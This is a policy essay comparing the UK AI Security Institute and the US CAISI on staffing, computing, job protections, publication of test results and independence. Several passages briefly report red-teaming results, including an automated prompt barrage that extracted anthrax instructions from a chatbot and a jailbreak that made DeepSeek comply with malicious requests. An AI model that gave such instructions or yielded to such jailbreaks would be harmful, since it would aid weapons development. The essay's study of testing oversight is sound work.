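The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI in May 2026. The institute's total is probably higher, because its website lists more than 100 technical staff as well as teams for policy, operations and strategy. An older description on the site lists just over 30 technical staff.

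CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount. Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI had around 30, or somewhat more depending on UK AISI's exact headcount. CAISI's small staff is well regarded and includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions and was CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

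The difference in size between UK AISI and CAISI may already affect their results. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this is weak evidence at best.

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was vulnerable in early 2025 because it was so new. Federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or more, when managers can dismiss them with little process. The institute did most of its hiring in 2024, so many of its staff would still have been on probation when the Trump administration ordered cuts across the government. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. Press reports the same month said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. NIST dismissed about 70 in March,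 but many experienced staff took the government's offers to resign or retire early. There is no reliable public count of how many of those who left tested AI models.

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had "experienced departures", without giving a number, and it has also lost two directors this year. In December 2025 NIST invited people to express interest in working at CAISI, but by November 2026 CAISI had stopped recruiting. Its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships), each with a notice that it "is not hiring at this time". The only route still on the page is a research associateship with one team through the National Academies, which takes applications in February and August.

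The page gives no reason for the halt. CAISI may have had no money for more staff because Congress had not yet acted on its larger 2027 budget. If Congress approves that budget, the centre will have to restart recruitment without a permanent director.

Rebuilding an agency's workforce can take a long time. The cybersecurity agency CISA lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, after Trump took office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Its acting director later planned to hire 300, but in September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CAISI would face the same delay with anyone who needed to see classified results, and it accepts only US citizens. UK AISI can recruit more widely, and a 25-year-old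 American leads its red team.

### Computing power

Testers need a lot of computing power because dangerous behaviour can be rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model explains how to make a weapon in 5% of attempts, testers who try ten times would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Trying sixty times would reduce that to less than 5%, but would need six times as much computing. In one session that The New York Times watched, UK AISI's red team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

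Tests of AI agents use even more computing power, because the model has to work through a long task. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Testers have to run the whole attack repeatedly to learn how reliably a model can finish it.

Developers usually run their unreleased models on their own servers, so they could limit how many attempts testers make. Testers can run open models such as GLM-5.2 themselves, but only if they have enough chips.

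In its founding plan for the institute, the UK government promised priority access to a network of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 specialised AI chips. CAISI has no similar guarantee, but it can buy cloud computing or work with the Energy Department's national laboratories. H.R. 9363 would not set aside any computing for CAISI. The House Science Committee approved that bill on the same day as another that would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This resource is a shared pool of computing that mainly serves academic researchers and students.

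A law could guarantee a testing body a share of public computing, measured in chip-hours per year. This would protect the body better than a sum of money if the price of computing rose, and an official who diverted the chips would leave a record. The share would need regular review, because larger models take more computing to test.

### What the move to the Cabinet Office put at risk

UK AISI kept its staff and mission when Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026, but some arrangements it relied on were internal to that department, including access to the public supercomputers. The research budget that pays for the supercomputers moved to the business department, while the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Officials could once settle priority access within one department, but it now probably needs agreement between two.

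Pay is also at risk. British departments set their own pay below the most senior grades, so the Cabinet Office inherited allowances for institute staff far above what most of its own staff earn. It has good reason to keep them, since the institute would struggle to recruit without them. But it was already cutting its own workforce, and the allowances would be an obvious target.

Matt Clifford, who had advised Keir Starmer on AI, argued that a reorganisation would tie up the most senior technology officials when they had urgent work to do, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. The trade association techUK named the institute among the projects that would lose momentum. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an industry estimate of six months' disruption and an Institute for Government estimate that setting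 up a new department costs at least £15 million, excluding lost productivity. However, Tim Flagg of UKAI, another trade association, thought a place in the Cabinet Office could raise AI's standing in government.

### Job protection and candour

No one can publish or suppress an embarrassing finding until a tester writes it down. That tester usually works several levels below the director, so protecting the director from dismissal does little to protect the tester.

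US civil servants who have passed probation have had strong protection against dismissal since the 1970s. An agency normally has to give them 30 days' written notice, state its reasons and let them reply. Dismissed employees can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement.

The Trump administration weakened job protections for career staff who influence policy. In January 2025 the president ordered the creation of a new category of federal job for them, now called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management completed the rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. The president decides which posts to include. Agencies can dismiss staff in these posts without the usual notice and appeal, and staff must take complaints of retaliation to their own agency instead of an independent investigator.

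A separate order in April 2025 ended the automatic retention of new employees after probation. They now lose their jobs unless managers certify that keeping them is in the public interest. After Trump dismissed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the board also lacked enough members to decide appeals for much of 2025.

The administration argues that managers need to be able to remove poor performers and staff who obstruct an elected president's policies. The rule forbids dismissing people for their political views, but a tester would struggle to prove that a bad performance review was really punishment for a report.

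Most of CAISI's testers appear to be scientists, who have a good argument that they do not make policy. But its frontier assessment team also writes briefings and memos for government officials, and its partnerships team develops guidelines for industry. An administration could describe either task as influencing policy. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to H.R. 9363 that excludes the centre's technical staff from the new category.

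Temporary experts have even less protection. Employees hired outside the competitive system usually gain the right to appeal a dismissal only after two years, and time in a temporary post limited to two years does not count. Someone on a two-year tour would probably leave before gaining that right, so the 15 experts in H.R. 9363 could be the centre's best-paid staff and among its easiest to dismiss.

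The two former CAISI officials who described its new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity because they worried about retaliation against staff who were still there.

UK AISI's employees have the ordinary protections of civil servants, including a code that requires them to be honest and impartial. A dismissed employee can go to an employment tribunal, and from January 2027 most workers will need only six months' service to claim unfair dismissal, down from two years. Tribunals usually award money and rarely get people their jobs back.

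### Tours of duty and the next employer

Short-term appointments bring in people who know how the newest models work, but they also create conflicts of interest. A researcher who expects to return to an AI company in a year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left a company may still own shares in it.

Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about $2.25 million, before allowing for new shares issued since. Hogarth called the decision "expensive", and few researchers could afford to do the same.

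American rules deal with these conflicts mainly by limiting what people can work on. Federal employees generally need permission to handle a matter involving a company they worked for in the past year. It is a crime for them to work on a matter that affects a company they hold shares in or are negotiating a job with, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies.

These rules restrict a testing body's staff for much of a short tour. For example, a researcher who left OpenAI for two years at CAISI would need permission to test OpenAI's models during her first year. If she then sought a job at Anthropic, she could not test its models while she was negotiating. A team of five would find it hard to cover for her. But a body that granted waivers freely would give critics a reason to doubt its results.

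A testing body could reduce the problem by having permanent staff lead each evaluation and sign the report, while short-term staff design the attacks. It could also pair testers from rival companies. Governments could pay departing staff to wait a few months before joining a developer whose models they had tested, but this would cost more and probably put off some applicants.

Excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would be simpler, but it would rule out many of the people who know the most. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who lead UK AISI's research, have between them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Collin Burns had a similar background and reportedly lost the CAISI job because of it. A published conflict-of-interest rule that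 applied equally to former employees of every company would at least make it harder to use a past employer as a political excuse.

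## The power to publish unwelcome results

After a tester records an unwelcome result, five parties can still keep it from the public: the company that supplied the model, the testing body's director, the host agency, the minister and the office of the head of government. In June 2026, according to press reports, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

### From the laboratory to the public

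If CAISI's cyber team found that an unreleased American model could break into a company's network without human help, the developer would normally hear first, because the testers send it feedback. Its agreement with CAISI may also let it object to publication. These agreements do not appear to be public, and CAISI may have changed the publication terms when it renegotiated older agreements.

The director decides whether to turn a test result into a report. A director whom the commerce secretary can dismiss at any time may never start one.

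NIST also reviews its scientists' work before release. The review catches errors, but a manager can use it to delay a report indefinitely. Near the end of the Biden administration, NIST finished a report on an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by exposing private data. *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), an article on the technology site MPost, says NIST withheld the report, along with other AI documents, because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. The exercise was part of another NIST programme, not CAISI's predecessor.

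The commerce secretary and the White House, both above NIST, can stop a report. If each of the five parties independently let through 90% of unwelcome reports, about 59% would reach the public (0.9 to the power of five). The share would be higher if they tended to object to the same reports.

### What CAISI published before the halt

By June 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a few of them. NIST's list of the centre's releases that month included guidance and research on testing methods as well as model assessments.

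Since Trump's return to office, the centre's main published assessments have covered Chinese models. NIST (2025) reported in September that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

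In late 2024, under Biden, the centre and the British institute published joint tests of American models conducted before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Later findings about American products came out mostly with the companies' cooperation. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had since fixed.

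### The halt of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, though Transformer later reported the halt too. CAISI continued to test models internally.

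The same sources said White House officials were also behind the May removal of the web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The administration does not appear to have explained the halt publicly. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. The executive order had already directed security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

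Secrecy and a struggle over who runs the tests seem more likely motives for the halt than a wish to protect American companies from embarrassment. Most of the assessments CAISI had been publishing made American models look better than Chinese ones, and OpenAI was urging officials to preserve the centre's power. But a general ban on publication would also stop any later report that embarrassed an American company.

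### Questions from Congress and a partial return

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, copying the commerce secretary. Budd (2026) supported a bigger role for the National Security Agency but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

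Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, nine days after completing it. On 23 July it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI launched the model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

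On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and requested an answer by 1 September. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber capabilities, so the lack of censorship findings there means little. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, safeguards and security in 21 pages and has no section on censorship. Whoever chose to leave the subject out could do so without blocking the whole report.

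The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". That overlooks two assessments from July, but CAISI does not appear to have published a new model assessment since. On 24 November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page still showed GLM-5.2 as its only news item, though the list was incomplete because it left out Kimi K3. At most, CAISI has resumed publishing on Chinese models.

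### What H.R. 9363 would have changed

Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish evaluations as the director sees fit. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Chris Fall, then the director, could have cited this clause to refuse Cairncross, who had no formal authority over the centre. But Lutnick could have dismissed Fall the same day. Fall could also have legally obeyed Cairncross, because "may" allows a director not to publish. The clause would have made the halt more awkward but probably not prevented it.

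The bill also requires a company's consent before anyone publishes information that the company shared with the director. This would not have affected the assessments of Chinese models, because CAISI downloads those models and runs them on cloud servers itself. It would matter much more for an unreleased American model that the developer hands over for testing. If the testers found that such a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the House Science Committee text does not settle whether their finding would count as the company's information, and a cautious government lawyer would probably ask the company for permission to publish it. Congress could add a sentence excluding the centre's own conclusions from the consent rule.

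Companies would have a weaker claim over tests of products already on sale. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of the public versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But some of its capability tests used versions with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

Publications would also have to follow NIST's internal review rules, as far as the director found this practicable and appropriate. Had the bill been law in June 2026, CAISI could have argued that the White House had no role in that review. But the bill sets no deadline for the review, and the head of NIST answers to the commerce secretary, so officials could have stopped the reports more quietly by leaving them under review.

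The secretary's yearly report to Congress would not have exposed the halt, because the bill does not require it to cover unpublished evaluations. If the secretary had to report how many evaluations the centre had completed, how many it had published and who had withheld the rest, Congress would not have to rely on leaks.

### What UK AISI publishes, and who decides

UK AISI publishes findings about named American models under its own name. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. It also publishes its methods and testing software, Inspect, which CAISI used for parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment.

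Detailed findings about weak safeguards often appear in the companies' own model reports rather than in the testing body's publications. The vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable appear in reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. A company has a good reason to control the timing, since it needs to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. But it also chooses the wording, and readers could not tell if it listed only three of ten flaws the institute had found.

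It is unclear who has the final say over the institute's own reports. Viscount Camrose left this open in his 2024 answer to Parliament, and no published rule seems to have settled it since. The institute is part of a government department, so a minister could presumably stop a report, although there is no public evidence that one has.

The UK AI Security Institute's reports on American models have been a fairly easy test of its freedom to publish unwelcome results, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not British companies. Ministers would find it harder to welcome a damaging report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

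### Four rules and two hard cases

A law could require the testing body to publish results by a set date, let its director decide, require a superior's approval, or have results sent confidentially to legislators. The choice among these rules matters most when a finding would help attackers or embarrass a company whose success the government wants to promote.

| Rule | Finding that embarrasses a national champion | Finding that would help attackers |
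|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish by a set date | Officials have to break the law to hide it | Dangerous unless testers can leave out details |
| Director's discretion | Depends on how easily someone can dismiss the director | The director can wait for a fix |
| Approval by a superior | The superior may want the company to succeed | Safe, but secrecy can become an excuse |
| Confidential reports to legislators | Legislators can respond but cannot tell voters | Only a few people learn the details |

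Suppose that, a month before a leading American AI developer goes public, testers find that outsiders can easily defeat its model's safeguards. If the report needs the commerce secretary's approval, the secretary, whose job is to promote American business, can suppress it. If the testing body's director decides, the director could be fired for publishing it. A fixed deadline makes publication routine, so the director doesn't have to make that choice. The Office for Budget Responsibility and the National Transportation Safety Board both have legal duties to publish.

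A confidential report would reach people who can call hearings and change budgets. But if it goes only to committee chairs, who may belong to the president's party, the opposition might never learn of it. The senior members of both parties would need to receive it at the same time.

A strict duty to publish results would also make some developers less willing to share unreleased models. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the duty only after a model's release, or by applying it first to tests of versions customers already use. Testers would still report privately to the developer before release.

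The second case needs more secrecy, because publishing a prompt that makes a popular chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent would help people who want to make one. Software security researchers handle a similar problem by delaying the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. Since 2025 it has announced within about a week which product is affected, without describing the flaw.

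A testing body could do something similar. If it found the nerve-agent prompt on 1 March, it would publish a notice by 8 March naming the model and the type of danger. The developer would have until 30 May to fix the problem. The testing body would then report whether the fix worked, but would never publish the prompt or the chemistry.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not fit this timetable. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so a fix may not be possible. Testers could still publish how dangerous the model is, so that governments and companies can prepare, and give the method only to officials with security clearance.

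### When officials ignore a duty to publish

A government can use the danger from attackers to avoid publishing, as the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office shows. The law requires the office to put its annual reports to Congress online. By August 2026 the office had moved the whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that needs a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

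A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. That risk may be real, but hiding every report goes much further than removing sensitive passages. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation. The duty to publish did not keep the reports online, but it let critics point to a broken law, whereas Khanna could only ask Lutnick for his reasons. A law for a testing body could require officials to justify each withheld passage to a committee and to send the full report to legislators on the day the minister receives it. If officials then removed the public version from a government website, the committee could publish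 its own copy.

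## What independence costs

Voters cannot remove the leaders of a testing body that is insulated from politics, and ministers who do not control the body may find it easy to ignore. It may also come to favour the developers that supply the models it tests and much of its staff.

### Answering to voters

The best reply to the objection about voters is that testers only measure, while elected ministers still decide what to do about the results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described UK AISI's work this way in a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that the institute's survey of AI capabilities was not intended to make policy recommendations.

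Economists have a stronger version of this reply for fiscal councils, the independent budget watchdogs that include the OBR and CBO. *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, 2017) presents a model in which voters cannot see how competent their politicians are. Voters may not know, for instance, whether a large deficit comes from bad management or bad luck. In this model, a council that explains the figures helps them tell the difference, which gives them more control over politicians.

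The same reasoning applies to AI. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Voters cannot easily judge whether ministers should have been better prepared, but they could if testers had published a relevant warning beforehand.

But testers sometimes do more than measure. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that month that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them, which is a judgement about the whole industry. According to 10 Downing Street, the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants those standards, so voters can hold him responsible for them. If a director with a protected post proposed standards that ministers opposed, the democratic objection would be harder to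 answer. CBO avoids this problem by making no recommendations.

Independence can also help ministers escape blame. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) lists this among the reasons politicians respect independent agencies. A minister who bought a risky model for hospitals could say the testers had raised no objection. Testers could make this harder by stating in every report which dangers they had not examined.

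### Drifting towards industry

Developers already influence testers through early access and future jobs, and that influence might grow if ministers supervised the testing body less closely. Hanretty and Koop discuss an older argument that an agency that depends less on politicians will depend more on industry. They found no clear support for a prediction based on this argument, but they did not measure independence from industry directly.

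The best reply is that companies can lobby ministers too. When the Trump administration was deciding what to do about Anthropic's models in 2026, business leaders were among those with influence over the president, and a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Keeping CAISI under a cabinet secretary did not keep companies out of the decision.

Ministers can also depend on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with partners including Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Even if the institute were independent of the Cabinet Office, it would still have reason to stay on good terms with developers.

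*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) concludes that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, from either politicians or the regulated industry. A testing body therefore needs separate protection against industry, such as conflict-of-interest rules and a legal right to test models.

### CAISI in the 2026 model decisions

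CAISI's experience shows that officials can ignore even a testing body they control. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved in the 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and in the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The centre had the technical knowledge in time. It had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and none worked at CAISI. They were the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director, the Commerce official responsible for export controls and three White House aides.

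The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But according to Transformer, the pressure on the Commerce Department to help reopen access to the models came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

The White House helped secure even CAISI's own testing agreements. Sriram Krishnan, then an adviser there, was part of the team that helped Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to early testing in May, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*.

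These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and CAISI's tests may have influenced the original restrictions in ways that nobody has described. If H.R. 9363, which guarantees the director a place in White House AI policy, had been law, Fall would probably have been in the discussions about Mythos, though the others could still have disregarded him.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

UK AISI has no statutory independence either, but its leaders have had much better access to the people in charge. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office described both roles as full-time.

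Since then she has been the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a lighter combination of roles that still links the testers to the team responsible for the government's AI strategy. She was also due to become a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Burnham was to appoint another adviser on AI "in due course".

Leung's earlier dual role gave the institute direct access to the prime minister, but it also combined testing AI with promoting it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data-centre building. Someone with all these tasks could be reluctant to publicise a finding that might deter investors. There is no public evidence that Leung withheld such a finding.

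Many regulators' statutes limit this kind of overlap. Hanretty and Koop score regulators' legal independence on about two dozen points, of which whether the head may hold another public office carries the most weight. Leung did not head the institute, but the same concern applies to its most senior technical post.

Leung's access, or the institute's, seems to have influenced Burnham. On 30 November he quoted the directors' letter at a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors had also written that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Leung had left the adviser's job two months before Burnham's remarks, so the institute's influence did not depend on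 her holding it.

### Closeness or resources

Money explains part of the difference between the two bodies. UK AISI has far more funding and staff, so it can run more tests and find more flaws. But CAISI had already tested an Anthropic model when officials made their decision, so a shortage of results cannot fully explain why CAISI had so little influence.

Closeness better explains that, but the two leaders also wanted different things from their testers. The institute's warning supported Burnham's case for international guardrails, whereas Trump has dismissed the need for them, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes. Burnham has also never had to decide whether to take a successful British company's model off the market, which would be much harder for him than quoting a letter.

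CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House could become a rough test of whether a testing body's influence depends more on closeness to the president or on money. CAISI's regular appropriation has stayed flat while its officials have moved closer to the president, so if its findings start to change decisions, closeness would look more important. It is a poor test, though, because the agency has also lost staff and has no permanent director.

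The OBR has neither a large budget nor close ties to the prime minister, and its findings carry more weight than either testing body's.

| | Legal independence | Yearly budget | Access to the head of government | Use of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Roughly £60–70 million | Close | The prime minister cites its warnings, but no release depends on its tests |
| CAISI in mid-2026 | None | $10–15 million | Distant | Little apparent weight in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 |
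| OBR | Strong | About £6 million | Limited by law and custom | The government bases its Budget on the forecasts |

The OBR's forecasts matter because the government has to use them or explain why it disagrees. This rule is the best reply to the claim that ministers will ignore an independent body. A similar rule could require departments to get UK AISI's assessment before buying a powerful AI system, and to publish their reasons if they went against it. The effect might be small. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) reports that many newer councils benefit from such "comply or explain" rules, but that experience with them has been mixed.

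### Independence in law and in practice

Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in seven fields from competition to food safety. They scored each regulator's statute on points such as the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and who controls the budget. They then used the careers of 321 chief executives to measure separately how independent each regulator was in practice.

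The study's measure of independence combines two figures. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive serves. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the regulator got a new chief executive within six months. A regulator with four heads in 20 years would have a turnover of 0.2. If the government changed five times in that period and the regulator got a new head within six months of one of those changes, its vulnerability would also be 0.2. Lower figures suggest more independence. The study's averages were 0.19 for turnover and 0.09 for vulnerability.

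In the raw data, legal independence and actual independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Once Hanretty and Koop controlled for other differences between countries, above all the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that can block a government's actions, regulators with more legal independence tended to be more independent in practice, but the effect was "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence, a typical gap between regulators, added about 0.2 to the score for actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, added more than twice as much.

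One study gives the example of Greece's financial markets regulator, whose entire board the government replaced after the 2004 election. To make the regulator as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to both become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the study's sample.

A chief executive may keep the job for years by doing what ministers want, which this measure would count as independence. The link with legal independence was statistically significant with a six-month window, but not with nine or twelve months. The law may also not be the cause, because governments that already tolerate independent experts are probably more willing to write strong protections for them.

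Beetsma and colleagues faced the same problem of reverse causation with fiscal councils. They used data from 1999 onward to compare budget forecasts in 27 European Union countries with what later happened. They accounted for lasting national differences, such as a tradition of careful budgeting, by comparing each country with itself before and after it had a council. They also removed shocks that hit every country in the same year.

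After a country gained a fiscal council, its forecasts of the primary balance (the government's budget balance before interest payments) were more accurate by about 1.1% of GDP, around two thirds of the average error. In Britain today, that would be more than £30 billion a year. The evidence is weak because the result was significant only at the 10% level in most versions of the analysis. Councils made no clear difference to growth forecasts, perhaps because governments already had to compete with private forecasters on growth. Countries with councils came closer to meeting their own limits on deficits and spending, but not on debt.

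A government that decides to clean up its finances might create a council and improve its forecasts at the same time, and the council would get the credit for the better forecasts. To rule this out, researchers look for something that affects whether a country creates a council but has no other effect on its forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues found nothing suitable and warn that causation "remains particularly difficult to establish".

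The study also tested whether councils with legal independence or protected budgets did better than the others, but could not identify any feature that mattered more. The sample was small, so this does not prove that such protections are useless. Still, the study offers some support for having a watchdog and almost none for any particular way of protecting it.

Melton, of University College London, reports that rules on selecting and removing judges are the only legal protections that make courts more independent in practice, although earlier studies disagree with one another. If the same is true of testing bodies, Parliament and Congress should worry more about who can appoint and dismiss the director than about a general declaration of independence. The comparison is imperfect because testing bodies, unlike judges, need companies to volunteer evidence.

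### Locking in the wrong task

A strong statute also makes mistakes harder to correct, and a law on AI testing is likely to contain some. UK AISI's 2023 list of tasks changed little more than a year later, when Peter Kyle dropped bias and DSIT added AI-enabled crimes such as making child sexual abuse images. By November 2026 the directors were warning the prime minister about AI systems that might soon build their successors without human involvement.

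Tests go out of date even faster than priorities, so a statute that listed particular tests would be obsolete long before it expired. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, it would grow about 180-fold in the five years that H.R. 9363 would last, for example from one hour to more than four working weeks.

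If Parliament had put the 2023 list of tasks into an act, Kyle would have needed another act to remove bias from it. People who wanted the institute to keep studying bias would have welcomed that, but it would have been just as hard to remove a task that no longer deserved protection.

Legislators who wait for the field to settle before drafting a law could miss their chance to pass one, or write a bad one in a hurry. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that laws tend to come in short bursts after long quiet periods, and that a frightening incident could suddenly create support for a stronger CAISI.

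A review clause lets legislators act early and correct the law later. It works best if the law separates rules that protect the testers' honesty from rules that describe their technical work. Limits on dismissing the director and a duty to publish do not become outdated when a new model appears, so they can be permanent. The list of dangers to test, the definition of a powerful model and any cap on staff will need to change, so the act could put them in a schedule that ministers may amend with the legislature's approval.

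*Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, suggests a related approach for American regulators whose leaders have lost protection from dismissal. Congress could bar changes to certain rules for a limited time. For a testing body, it could fix the publication rules for four years and then allow changes again. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have to follow the same rules until the four years ended.

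An act taking effect on 1 January 2028 could require outside reviewers to report by 1 January 2030 and every two years after that. Ministers would have six months to propose changes to the technical schedule. If they proposed nothing, or the legislature rejected their changes, the old schedule would stay in force.

Reviews can still be dangerous if they make a body justify its existence, as Pat McFadden's did in 2025. A review clause for a testing body should limit reviews to whether its tasks and powers still fit the technology. It should also name the reviewers or the committee that chooses them, because a minister who picked them could use the review to get rid of tests that had embarrassed the government.
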